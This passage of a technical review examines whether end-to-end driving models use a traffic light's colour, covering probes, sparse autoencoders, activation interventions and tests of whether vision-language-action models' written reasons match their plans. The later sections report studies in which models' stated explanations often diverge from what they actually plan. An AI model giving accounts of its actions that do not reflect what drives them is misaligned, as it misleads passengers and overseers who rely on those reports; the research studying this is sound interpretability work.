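| Test14-random, replay | 93.48 | 95.21 | 93.79 | 92.36 |
| Test14-random, reactive | 92.24 | 93.89 | 93.09 | 91.79 |
| Average | 90.69 | 91.92 | 90.81 | 88.88 |
| Red-light violations | not reported | not reported | 3.88% | 2.03% |

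Adding the colour raised all six scores, by between 0.29 and 1.86 points. The nuPlan score ignores red-light violations, so these gains don't show that the policy stopped at more red lights. The colour may have helped by indicating whether cross traffic was about to move. This explanation fits the larger average gain in replay (1.67 points, versus 0.79 in the reactive tests), because replayed cars don't brake to avoid a collision.

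The gain may also be partly chance. The paper describes both experiments as using the same setup, and both include a policy given the colour but no red-light reward. Yet these two policies differ by 3.5 points on the hard replay test, and the second one's average of 90.81 is barely higher than the 90.69 without the colour. Either results vary considerably between training runs, or the setups differed in a way the paper doesn't mention.

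The red-light reward had a clearer effect on the behaviour it was meant to change, cutting the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%. The rate counts only violations in scenes where the recorded human driver obeyed the light, which is a sensible way to exclude scenes with faulty signal data. But the paper doesn't report how many of the scenes contained a red light, so the policy could have run much more than 2.03% of the red lights it encountered.

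All six driving scores fell by 1.21 to 3.14 points when the researchers added the reward. *DriveZero* presents this as a limitation of the nuPlan score, which gives no credit for the improvement at red lights. That explains why the scores didn't rise, but not why they fell. The policy may have lost progress by stopping more often, or it may have become worse at avoiding collisions. Separate progress and collision scores would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper gives them only for its main teacher.

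The main teacher, which the camera-only student copies, received the light's colour as an input, but its reward had no penalty for running red lights. Its average nuPlan score was 93.01, higher than the recorded human drives in the same tests. The policy that ran fewer red lights scored lower, so a team choosing between policies by this score would reject it.

These experiments compare separately trained policies, so they don't measure how much any one policy depends on the colour. The paper reports no test that switches the colour value from red to green within a scene. Any effect in such a test would apply only to the teacher, because the student has to find the colour in its camera images.

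### The colour as an extra output: RedLight-VLA

*RedLight-VLA*, from researchers at Qualcomm and related companies, instead trains a model to output the traffic light's colour from its internal activations. The model receives five images from a front camera, the car's motion over the past 1.6 seconds, a map and the route. A small language model combines these inputs, and a separate decoder produces a path for the next five seconds.

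The researchers add three blank tokens to the language model's input, one for the traffic light and two for the stop line. The tokens start with the same values in every scene, and the model's attention can move information about the scene into them. A small network reads the traffic-light token and predicts whether a light governs the car and, if so, whether it is red or green. Another network reads the other two tokens and predicts whether there is a stop line, how far away it is and which way it runs.

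The training labels come from existing perception software, which saves human labelling but passes on the software's mistakes. The labels don't include yellow. The training error adds the errors in the light and stop-line predictions to the error in the plan, but counts the colour prediction only when a relevant light is present. The decoder can read all the other tokens as well as the three.

A second change gives more weight to examples of braking and accelerating, which are rare in ordinary driving. Hard braking appears in about 1.5% of the frames. These examples can count up to 15 times as much as ordinary ones before the researchers rescale the weights to average 1. The running example's stop at 2.88 m/s² would qualify as sustained braking, which requires more than 1.5 m/s² for at least half a second, but fall just short of the 3 m/s² threshold for hard braking.

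With both changes, the reported colour agreed with the perception software's label 93.7% of the time. The prediction of whether a relevant light was present agreed about 95% of the time, and the predicted distance to the stop line was off by 2.6 m on average. The tokens therefore contain a good deal of information about the light, although the software's labels can themselves be wrong.

The effect on the plans was much smaller. The researchers compared the plans with recorded driving and counted two kinds of mistake. A red-light overshoot is a plan that crosses the stop line when the human driver stayed behind it. A false stop is a plan that slows below 1 m/s at a green light when the human driver kept going.

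| Version | Red-light overshoot | False stop at green | Speed error at the line (m/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 |
| With the extra tokens | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 |
| With the extra tokens and new weights | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 |

The full version overshoots slightly less often at red but makes more false stops at green. In 1,000 suitable red-light frames and 1,000 suitable green-light frames, the original model would make 105 mistakes (73 overshoots and 32 false stops) and the full version 107 (68 overshoots and 39 false stops). A model that had become better at telling red from green should make fewer mistakes overall. These results look more like a general tendency to stop, and the researchers describe a conservative bias. They give no uncertainty intervals, so even the half-point fall in overshoots could be noise.

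The speed error at the stop line fell more, by 12.7%. With the tokens alone, it fell by somewhat under half as much. The researchers didn't report these three measures for a model with only the new weights, so it's hard to tell how much each change contributed. The tests were also open-loop, so the car's recent motion may often have shown that the human driver was already braking.

The researchers didn't test whether changing the tokens would change the plan, and they say that the 93.7% agreement doesn't show that the decoder uses the colour. A larger improvement in the plans wouldn't have shown this either, because training the model to predict the colour also changes the network that processes everything else. The plans could improve because of better image features, even if the decoder didn't use the traffic-light token.

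To test whether the plan depends on the traffic-light token, a tester could run the model on two versions of a scene that differ only in the light's colour, then copy the token's activations from the green version into the red one. If the planned action changes from stopping to driving on, the plan depends on the token. If the plan is still to stop, the colour may be reaching the decoder through the other tokens, or the model may be stopping for another reason. Changing the light in the image as well would help distinguish these cases.

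## Can the light's colour be read from inside a model not built to report it?

Most end-to-end models have neither a list of named concepts nor a token reserved for the traffic light, but researchers can still analyse them. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that affect the model's output. Linear probes test whether a chosen fact can be read from the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders split the activations into features without a preset list of facts, and people then try to name the features.

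### Heat maps

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built an early heat map for a network that steers from a front camera. The network divides the image into 200 cells and gives each one an attention weight, with the weights summing to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by its weight before computing the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The heat map overlays these weights on the image and is bright on lane markings, guardrails and cars ahead.

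A bright region on the map doesn't always affect the steering. The network may give weight to roadside bushes because signs often stand in such places, but its later layers may not use them. Kim and Canny therefore grouped the bright areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. They removed the blobs that had no such effect, which made up 62% of the blobs in one set of recordings and 58% in another.

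These figures concern steering, mostly on highways. Kim and Canny also dropped every frame in which the car was moving at less than 1 m/s, which would exclude any wait at a red light. The masking step would work equally well for speed, but it would not show whether the model responds to colour. If blacking out a red signal changes the model's plan from stopping to driving on, the signal clearly mattered. But the model might slow for any signal, whatever its colour, because signals mark intersections. Masking removes the whole signal instead of turning it green, so the test can't distinguish a response to red from a response to any signal.

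A heat map can highlight the right object without showing which of its features the network uses. In *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making*, Sagar, Taparia and colleagues (2024) trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box. Common heat-map methods highlighted the box, and many of the 20 engineering students in a survey guessed that the network had learned to recognise orange. A test of the network's activations indicated that it had mainly learned to tell dark objects from light ones, and changing the box's brightness changed the network's confidence. A red lamp differs from a green one in hue, brightness and height on the pole, and a heat map would highlight the same signal whichever of these the model used.

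*Conditional Vehicle Trajectories Prediction in CARLA Urban Environment* (2019) includes a heat map that highlights the traffic light when it is relevant. It also compares the network's predictions for a queue of cars at a red light and just after the light turns green. At red, the network predicts that every car will stay still. Just after the change, it predicts that the first car will move off while the others wait. Little else in a stationary queue changes at that moment, so the two predictions are better evidence than the heat map that the network responds to colour.

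### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, researchers run a trained model on labelled images and record its activations at one layer. They then train a simple classifier on those activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a light that is either red or green, the classifier computes

s = w · (f − μ)/σ + b,

where f is the list of activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over the training images, and w and b are learned. A positive s means "red" and a negative s means "green". If the probe succeeds on new images, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell the colours apart.

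A probe can score well on ordinary driving images without detecting the light's colour. In the constructed example with 200 scenes, most red scenes had a stopped car and most green ones didn't, so a probe that detected only stopped cars would get the colour right in 180 scenes, or 90%. On pairs of images that differ only in the light's colour, the same probe would score 50%, no better than guessing.

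Nobody appears to have published a probe for the light's colour that uses such matched pairs. *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest test. Networks were first trained in CARLA to predict driving actions, and a small second network was then trained to read four facts from their features, including whether there was a red traffic light. The second network had several layers, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. The features also drew on the car's speed, which was an input to the first network. A stationary car is often at a red light, so speed alone could have helped the second network detect the red light.

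### What matched images reveal

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *ReactBench-AD*, used CARLA to make matched images for other concepts. The matched scenes were identical except for one fact: whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel was present, how many there were, which side of the road a pedestrian was on, which of a truck's two blinkers was lit, or which way a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. The objects stood 5 to 50 m from the camera. The researchers trained probes at every layer of six small vision-language models and tested the probes on a town absent from the training images. These models answer questions about images and don't plan a path, although one had extra training on driving scenes.

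The probes detected presence most easily. From the middle layers of the image-processing part onwards, they were almost perfect at 5 to 20 m and less accurate at 30 to 50 m. They were fairly accurate on small counts, but mostly failed to identify which way a pedestrian was facing.

The blinkers are the nearest case to a traffic light, since the images differ only in which small lamp is lit. In the image-processing part, probes that averaged over the whole image were close to guessing. In the middle layers of the language model, their accuracy at short range jumped from about 55% to about 95% for most models. Averaging discards position, so the researchers also averaged the left and right sides of the image separately. This made the lit blinker partly readable at an earlier stage, especially at 5 m. At 20 m or more, too little information about the blinkers remained for the language model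 to recover.

Position matters for traffic lights too, since a model's activations could encode that there is a red light without encoding that the light for the car's lane is red.

Distance may be an even bigger problem. The camera in these tests had a 90-degree view and produced images 1,920 pixels wide, so an object of width s at distance d appears about 960s/d pixels wide. A traffic-light lamp 30 cm across is about 12 pixels wide at 25 m. If the car is 25 m from the stop line and the signal hangs on the far side of a 20 m intersection, the lamp is 45 m away and only about 6 pixels wide. A lit traffic light is brighter than a truck's blinker and more common in training data, so its colour may be readable from inside the model at greater distances than the blinker was, but only a test with traffic lights can confirm this.

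### A readable fact can go unused

Theodoridis and colleagues also asked the models about the images and compared the answers with what probes could read from the final layer. The table gives the results for the truck's blinkers at 5 m, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Model's own answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ovis2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 99.9% |
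| VST, with reinforcement learning | 81% | 99.7% |
| VST, without reinforcement learning | 58% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 50% | 99.9% |
| DriveFusionQA (trained on driving) | 50% | 89.2% |

A probe on InternVL3.5's final activations almost always classified left and right correctly, but the model's answers were no better than chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the probe can't recover the information from the final layer either. The results for the direction a pedestrian was facing were closer to a perceptual failure, with 45–53% of answers correct and probe accuracy of 61–67%.

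Distinguishing perceptual from cognitive failures helps an engineer decide what to repair. Better image processing might fix a perceptual failure, whereas a cognitive failure calls for changing how the model learns to connect what it has encoded with its answers. A driving model that runs a red light may have lost the colour, or it may have retained the colour but failed to use it, as happened with the obstacle that Cercola and colleagues studied.

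Probes can also predict driving errors without identifying their cause. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of three driving models to warn of failures up to two seconds ahead. For DriveTransformer, the probe rated a moment shortly before a failure as riskier than another moment about 83% of the time, compared with 72% for the best existing monitor tested.

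In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the risk score rises before the car runs a red light. But the training labels grouped red-light violations with stop-sign violations and leaving the route, so the probe did not need to learn the light's colour. Removing the activations for the car's own motion and plan damaged the warnings most. The score may therefore rise because the car is approaching the line too fast, even if the activations contain no information about the light. Liang and colleagues note that attributing a failure to a cause would require interventions.

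### Changing what a probe reads

A probe can also be used to intervene, because its weights w define a direction in the activations. Adding a multiple of that direction should move the model's internal state from, for example, "no pedestrian" towards "pedestrian". Theodoridis and colleagues did this while the models described images. The descriptions changed as intended in at least 94% of usable cases for pedestrians and in 77% to 100% for the blinkers. The test was fairly lenient, because they tried five strengths and counted a success if any of them worked while the rest of the description stayed accurate.

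One exception is DriveFusionQA, a model trained on driving scenes. Probes could read the number of pedestrians well from its activations, but changing that number altered the model's description in only 3 of 38 cases. The model often produced stock sentences about the car driving forward instead. The researchers suspect that the training weakened the link between the count and the text, though they didn't search for the best way to intervene.

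*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied probing to driving models that receive data about roads and vehicles instead of camera images. One model learned by imitation, another learned by trial and error, and a third predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. The probes read where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later, on a grid of cells 12.5 m wide. Because the models receive the vehicles' positions directly, the researchers also trained probes on the raw inputs to measure how much the models' processing added.

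In near-collisions, the first two models gave clear internal emphasis to the dangerous vehicle only in the last second. The researchers then changed the activations so that another vehicle seemed to be heading into the car's path, or corrected a wrong prediction. The car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for the multi-vehicle model.

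These changes suggest that the models use their predictions of other vehicles when planning. But the "plan" here is a probe's reading of later activations, so a change in it doesn't establish that the car would have driven differently. The results for the first two models also don't cover traffic lights, because Jeon and colleagues excluded every scene that had one due to the simulator's limits. To adapt the experiment to traffic lights, a tester could add a probe's "red" direction to the activations for a green light, then measure the speeds in the model's actual plan.

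### Splitting activations into features

A probe can find only what its designer chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without such a choice. It addresses the problem that a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to name one by one. From a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes feature values z and uses them to rebuild the activations:

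z = E(x), x̂ = Dz.

Each column of D is the activation pattern for one feature. Training minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖², and a common version keeps only the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining feature represents one recognisable thing.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, fitted sparse autoencoders to GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate plans and chooses the best. GTRS uses the camera images and the car's speed, acceleration and route command to compute a separate list of activations for each candidate. Small output networks called heads turn this list into predicted scores for progress, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other qualities. The autoencoder sits just before the heads and replaces the original activations with its reconstruction of them. Everything that affects the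 scores must therefore pass through the autoencoder's features, much as in a concept bottleneck, except that the features have not yet been named.

The version they chose has 256 features, of which up to 64 are active for each plan. To name the features, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated each one most strongly, grouped features that tended to be active together, made heat maps for individual features, and removed inputs to see which features changed. They identified features for cars ahead and one for yellow road markings at left turns. They describe groups for intersections, following other traffic and straight roads, but no feature for a red or green light.

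### The "car ahead" feature

To connect features to heads, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced one feature value at a time with its average over the dataset. The influence of feature i on head h is the average size of the resulting change:

I(h, i) = average of |h(z) − h(z with zᵢ set to its average)|.

The diagram includes only the links whose influence exceeded a set fraction of the strongest influence on the same head. Because this threshold is relative, every head keeps at least one link, even if nothing influences it much. The diagram therefore shows which features matter most to a head, but not whether their effect is large.

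One link runs from feature 58, labelled "car ahead", to the head that predicts traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute it to a correlation in the recordings, where a car close in front often coincides with an intersection or a traffic light. The head could therefore use the car as a proxy for the light, the kind of shortcut that makes a model brake for queues of cars instead of the light's colour.

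If a truck hides the signal, a stopped car ahead is reasonable evidence that the light is red, so the link is not necessarily a fault. It is a problem if the head relies on the car even when the signal is visible. One could test for this by comparing the head's output with and without a car ahead, at both red and green lights. The published influence has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether a car ahead raises or lowers the predicted compliance.

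### Silencing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also set three features (177, 59 and 71) to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they were influential and closely correlated with it. They did not name any of the three. The table shows how the chosen plans then scored on NAVSIM, where 1 is the best possible score.

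| Measure | All features active | Three silenced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |

The planner became safer on most measures but made less progress. The original planner scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, so part of the overall gain only recovers the performance lost by adding the autoencoder. The choice of autoencoder matters about as much as the silencing. With nothing silenced, the planner scored between 0.418 and 0.552 across five autoencoders of the same basic type that differed in their number of features or in k.

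The improvement is still evidence that the three features affected which plans GTRS chose, but it is less clear what they represent. A car that covers less ground has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road, so silencing any feature that favours fast plans might produce similar results. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report the effect of silencing three other features of similar influence, which would have been a useful comparison.

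### Why the traffic-light score hardly moved

Traffic-light compliance had almost no room to improve. If the score is a simple pass rate, it rose from 9,987 to 9,989 passes per 10,000 scenes. The silenced features also didn't include feature 58, so the result doesn't test whether the "car ahead" link causes violations.

NAVSIM gives a plan full marks for traffic-light compliance unless it runs a red light, and in most scenes no plan could run one. Suppose a planner could run a red light in 2% of scenes and did so in a third of them. It would score 1 − 0.02/3, or about 0.993, despite a violation rate similar to the lowest that *LaWanle* measured on Odyssey. Löwens and colleagues found about the same score in NAVSIM's first stage for a rule that keeps the car at its current speed. According to *DriveZero*, NAVSIM also doesn't count violations in scenes where the human driver ran the light.

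The head that predicts this score is hard to interpret for a related reason. The table shows what it should output for different plans.

| Light for the car's lane | Candidate plan | Correct output |
|---|---|---:|
| None | any | 1 |
| Green | any | 1 |
| Red | stops before the line | 1 |
| Red | crosses the line | 0 |

An output of 1 can mean that the light is green, that the plan stops for a red light, or that there is no light. The scenes with the highest outputs are therefore a poor guide to what the head has learned about signals. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend studying the lowest outputs instead. They also suggest that future models predict violations directly, so that a high output would indicate evidence of a red light.

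The head could still help to reveal the colour if a tester chose a candidate plan whose correct output depends on it. For a plan that holds 12 m/s across the line, the head should output 1 on green and 0 on red, whereas for a plan that stops it should output 1 on either. Motzkus and Bernhard used a similar approach for collisions and found that the "car ahead" features influenced the collision heads much more strongly for plans likely to hit the car in front than for the safe plans that GTRS normally chooses.

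### Are the names right?

The usual objection to this kind of analysis is that the feature names are guesses. If the ten scenes that most strongly activate a feature all show a queue at a red light, the feature could be named "car ahead", "red light", "brake lamps" or "stationary traffic". NAVSIM also contains several scenes from the same drive, so the ten may share a street or similar weather as well. Heat maps for single features are of limited help. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that a feature may encode lighting or the layout of the whole scene, neither of which has a clear location, and that the design of GTRS can make the centre of the image look important when it isn't.

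The autoencoder also affects which features are found. In the version with 256 features, the feature that best matched each fact about the car's own state (its speed, acceleration and route command) had an average correlation of 0.85 with that fact. In two versions with 1,024 features, the average fell to 0.80 and 0.76 because the information was spread over more features. Another autoencoder could split one "red light" feature into several, or merge it with "car ahead".

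An autoencoder could also lose the colour altogether. The chosen one reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations, yet the planner's overall score dropped from 0.524 to 0.496, so the missing 0.5% mattered for driving. A light's colour affects few scenes in NAVSIM, so an autoencoder could discard it with little increase in average error. Failing to find a "red light" feature is therefore weak evidence that the planner does not represent the colour.

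The best way to check a feature's label is to compare pairs of images that differ in only one respect. A feature labelled "red light" should respond when only the light changes and stay nearly the same when only the car ahead disappears. This should hold at different distances and in different towns, since a feature that responds only on one street may represent that street instead of the light.

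If silencing a feature, by setting it to zero, changes the plan, the heads used something that the feature carried, whatever its name. If the plan stays the same, the feature may still matter, because other features can carry the same information. GTRS, for instance, has several overlapping features for a car ahead, so silencing one might change little. Zero is also ambiguous for a "red light" feature, as it could mean a green light, no light or an unknown colour. A better test of colour would copy in the values of all the relevant features from a matched green scene, as *RedLight-VLA* does with the traffic-light token, while keeping the candidate plans the same.

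## Do the reasons that driving models write match what they do?

A vision-language-action model that writes its reasons avoids the naming problem of sparse autoencoders, because a reason such as "slow down for the red light" is already in plain language. The written reason may still be largely unrelated to the car's speed. The model can write that sentence but stop for another reason, or write it and plan to drive on.

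In 2018, before VLAs existed, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues published BDD-X, a dataset that pairs driving with written explanations of the driver's actions. Chembu and colleagues class it as a test of association only, because it doesn't measure how the driving would change if the scene changed. Many current models write the reason before the plan, so the reason looks like a step towards the plan.

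### How the words reach the plan

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* presents a VLA that combines planning with "Chain of Causation" reasoning, which ties each driving decision to its causes in the scene. For the car 25 m from a red light, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A vision-language model takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short sentence, such as "slow down for the red light".
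3. It keeps the activations for the images and for every word it has written.
4. A separate part, the action head, starts from random numbers and refines them into a 6.4-second path, drawing on those stored activations.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and that of ORION, another VLA. ORION's language model answers three questions in turn, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It then processes the images and all three answers together, and a planner turns the result into a path. A third model, AutoVLA, writes its reason and then continues the same output with tokens that each stand for a short movement of the car.

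Manalu and colleagues write the two steps as probabilities:

c ~ p(c | x), a ~ p(a | c, x).

Here x stands for the images, the car's motion and any instructions, c is the written reason, and a is the plan. The second step takes both x and c as inputs, so the model can plan the stop from x alone. Imitation learning doesn't prevent this, because it scores the reason and the plan separately, much as it would with a light colour reported as an extra output.

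### How often the plan matches the words

The simplest check compares each sentence the model writes with the plan that follows it, and the share of mismatches is called the say-do gap. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 recorded clips. When the model wrote that it would stop, the plan didn't include a stop in 37.9% of cases. When it wrote that it would slow down, the plan didn't include a slowdown in 31%. Plans to keep the lane or nudge sideways always matched the text.

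The figure for stops may be too high, because a plan passed only if it ended below 0.5 m/s. A car travelling at 12 m/s, 100 m from the stop line, needs to brake at only 0.72 m/s². After 6.4 seconds it would still be doing 7.4 m/s, so its plan would fail even though the car had begun a proper stop.

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front-camera images and covered a tenth of their area. In 14.3% of 265 usable runs, the plan changed but the explanation stayed the same, so a reader would have missed the change. Both changed in 83.4% of runs. The researchers count these as faithful, which is generous because a new random seed alone produced inconsistent explanations in 88 of the 100 clips. The explanation and the plan can therefore both change without one depending on the other. The study reports no separate results for traffic lights.

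*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports a manual review of 150 pairs of sentences and plans from the newer Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers first checked each sentence against the scene, without looking at the plan, and found a third of the sentences unreliable, mostly because they described something that wasn't there. "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red" passed because the signal in the image was red. Of the 100 reliable sentences, 26 were paired with plans that didn't follow them. Seven of those 26 plans were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

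For sideways movement, Manalu and colleagues found much less agreement between written reasons and plans than Mayumu and colleagues did. Alpamayo-R1's plan went to the stated side in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, both no better than chance. AutoVLA's plan did so in 187 of 202 scenes.

The method may explain part of the difference. Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the path ended on, and a bend in the road can reverse that. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. But the lane curved right, and relative to the lane's centre the car had moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, as it had written. Small nudges are easy to misjudge this way, but AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 m apart at the median, which suggests many were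 full turns.

### Changing the words

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the plan depends on the sentence. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, for example, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn. Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the written reasons of four models and let each model plan again from the same images. They tried five edits:

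- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
- **Rewrite:** have a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- **Negate:** reverse the decision with a fixed template, for example by replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a clear road and steady speed.

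The table gives each edit's average effect on the plan, minus the effect of a paraphrase, as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blank cameras (m) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2.41 |
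| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a changed decision. Alpamayo 1.5 reacts more to the changed decision, so the content of its sentence has some influence on its plan. But even the strongest edit moved the plan by only 0.64 m on average, 19.5% as much as blanking the cameras did.

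For a decision about speed, 0.64 m is very little. If the car in the running example switched from stopping at the line to holding 12 m/s, its path would move by about 19 m on average over 6.4 seconds. Many of the edits concern smaller manoeuvres, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A few large changes could also produce a small average. If 3% of the plans moved by 19 m and the rest didn't change, the average would be about 0.6 m. It would be useful to know how often an edit turned a stop into a plan to drive on.

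AutoVLA's planned direction usually matches its stated one, but changing the stated decision hardly affects the plan. Alpamayo 1.5's plan matched its stated direction less often but is more sensitive to the content of the model's text. Agreement between text and plan therefore does not reliably show whether the plan depends on the text.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the images and had the model write and plan again. They prepared such images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. The models never wrote as if the erased object were still there, so their text does depend on the images. The plan didn't always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its sentence from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, but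 its planned path stayed almost the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

None of these tests isolates the colour of a traffic light. The only signal in the printed examples, a green one at a toll gate, appears in an example of deleting a sentence.

### A red light that exists only in the text

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test on traffic lights. In CARLA, they had ORION drive along an empty city street with the signal fixed at green. At every step, they replaced its three answers with text describing a red light 20 m ahead and an instruction to slow down and stop.

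The car drove faster, averaging 8.18 m/s over three runs, compared with 6.45 m/s when ORION used its own text, and it braked at 2 steps per run instead of about 20. In a separate open-loop test, the red-light text lengthened the planned path by more than 0.1 m at 44.5% of steps and shortened it by that much at 7.5%. Reinserting ORION's own answers changed almost nothing, so the method of replacing the text didn't cause the effect.

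The word "red" probably didn't cause the change in speed. Text about a pedestrian or an animal in the lane raised the speed as much as text containing "red" did, and so did answers consisting of the word "depicts" three times. Repeating "depicts" 150 times per answer slowed the car to 3.53 m/s. Text that had accompanied real braking slowed the car just as much after its words were shuffled. ORION's plan depends on features of its text such as length rather than on meaning, so a passenger who read "the light is red, so I will stop" would learn very little about why the car slowed.

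Without intervention, ORION nevertheless appeared consistent. The table compares it with Alpamayo 1.5 at traffic lights fixed to red or green. Accuracy covers only the moments when the text mentions the light, and a match means the stated action and the plan are compatible.

| Measure (%) | ORION, 10–20 m | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m | Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
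| Red: text mentions the light | 100 | 85.5 | 50.8 | 88.5 |
| Red: colour correct | 80.7 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 87.3 |
| Red: stated action matches plan | 83 | 77 | 67 | 96 |
| Green: text mentions the light | 99.6 | 92.8 | 41.8 | 77.5 |
| Green: colour correct | 68.5 | 70.4 | 92.3 | 95.6 |
| Green: stated action matches plan | 84 | 88 | 55 | 50 |

Within 10 m of a red light, ORION mentioned the signal 85.5% of the time and got its colour right in 54% of those mentions, so it correctly reported a red light about 46% of the time. ORION was trained on data from CARLA, so unfamiliar images don't explain these errors. Alpamayo 1.5 named the colour more reliably, even though it was trained on real images. Its stated actions matched its plans less often at green lights, partly because the model still wrote that it should slow down when the car was already moving very slowly.

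Alpamayo 1.5 responded to edited text in the expected direction. With text about a car blocking the lane, its planned path on the empty street was 0.39 m shorter after two seconds, which corresponds to braking at only about 0.2 m/s². With an instruction to accelerate, the path was 0.08 m longer. The slowing effect grew when the model drove. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which corresponds to braking at about 1.2 m/s². This may be because, once the car begins to slow, the model's input includes a history of slowing, which makes it more likely to slow further.

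The street and its buildings came from a simulator that Alpamayo hadn't trained on. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to weaken the model's use of the images and exaggerate the influence of the text, so they treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. They didn't give Alpamayo the red-light text.

### Plans that follow the car's own motion

If the written reasons have little influence on speed, something else must set it. To find out what, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained language-model planners with different inputs missing. Their 50,000 training examples came from nuPlan recordings. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons; it was given the recorded future path and had to explain it without revealing that it had been given the path. The table shows the main planner's scores, out of 100, for three-second plans.

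| Version | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---:|---:|
| All inputs and a written reason | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| All inputs, no written reason | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No images and no written reason | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and a written reason, but no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| All inputs, decision replaced by one from another scene | 92.39 | 92.17 |

The planner without images can't detect traffic lights, yet it scores as well as the full version. The shortcut from the car's own motion therefore also appears in models that write explanations. However, the scores are a weak test of behaviour at lights because the nuPlan score doesn't penalise running a red light.

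Song and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes. In the final layer, 27% of the attention from the plan's tokens went to the car's motion and route, 19% to the written reason and less than 2% to the images. As with heat maps, attention doesn't prove influence. The written reason received 19% of the attention, but replacing the decision in it barely affected the score.

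In one of the paper's examples, the car is waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby, and the model correctly writes that it should stay stopped. The researchers then add a small false sideways component to the car's reported velocity. The model still writes that it should wait for the light, but it now plans to swerve. The plan clearly contradicts the correct explanation, though this is a single example. The size of the false velocity is also unclear, because the paper scales it to the car's speed and this car was standing still.

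Cercola and colleagues made a similar comparison on Alpamayo 1.5, using 120 real clips. They changed one input at a time and measured how far the plan shifted along the road and across it. Removing the ego history shifted the plan along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written reason had the smallest effect. For movement across the road, the images mattered much more relative to ego history.

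Some of that dependence is reasonable, because planning requires the current speed. But relative to ego history, the images had less influence on speed than on steering, and traffic lights mainly affect speed.

### An obstacle that the model encodes but hits

Cercola and colleagues tested whether ego history displaces more important evidence by placing stationary obstacles in the car's lane in CARLA, 8 to 30 m ahead. They paired each scene with an otherwise identical one without the obstacle. None of the scenes used a traffic light as the hazard.

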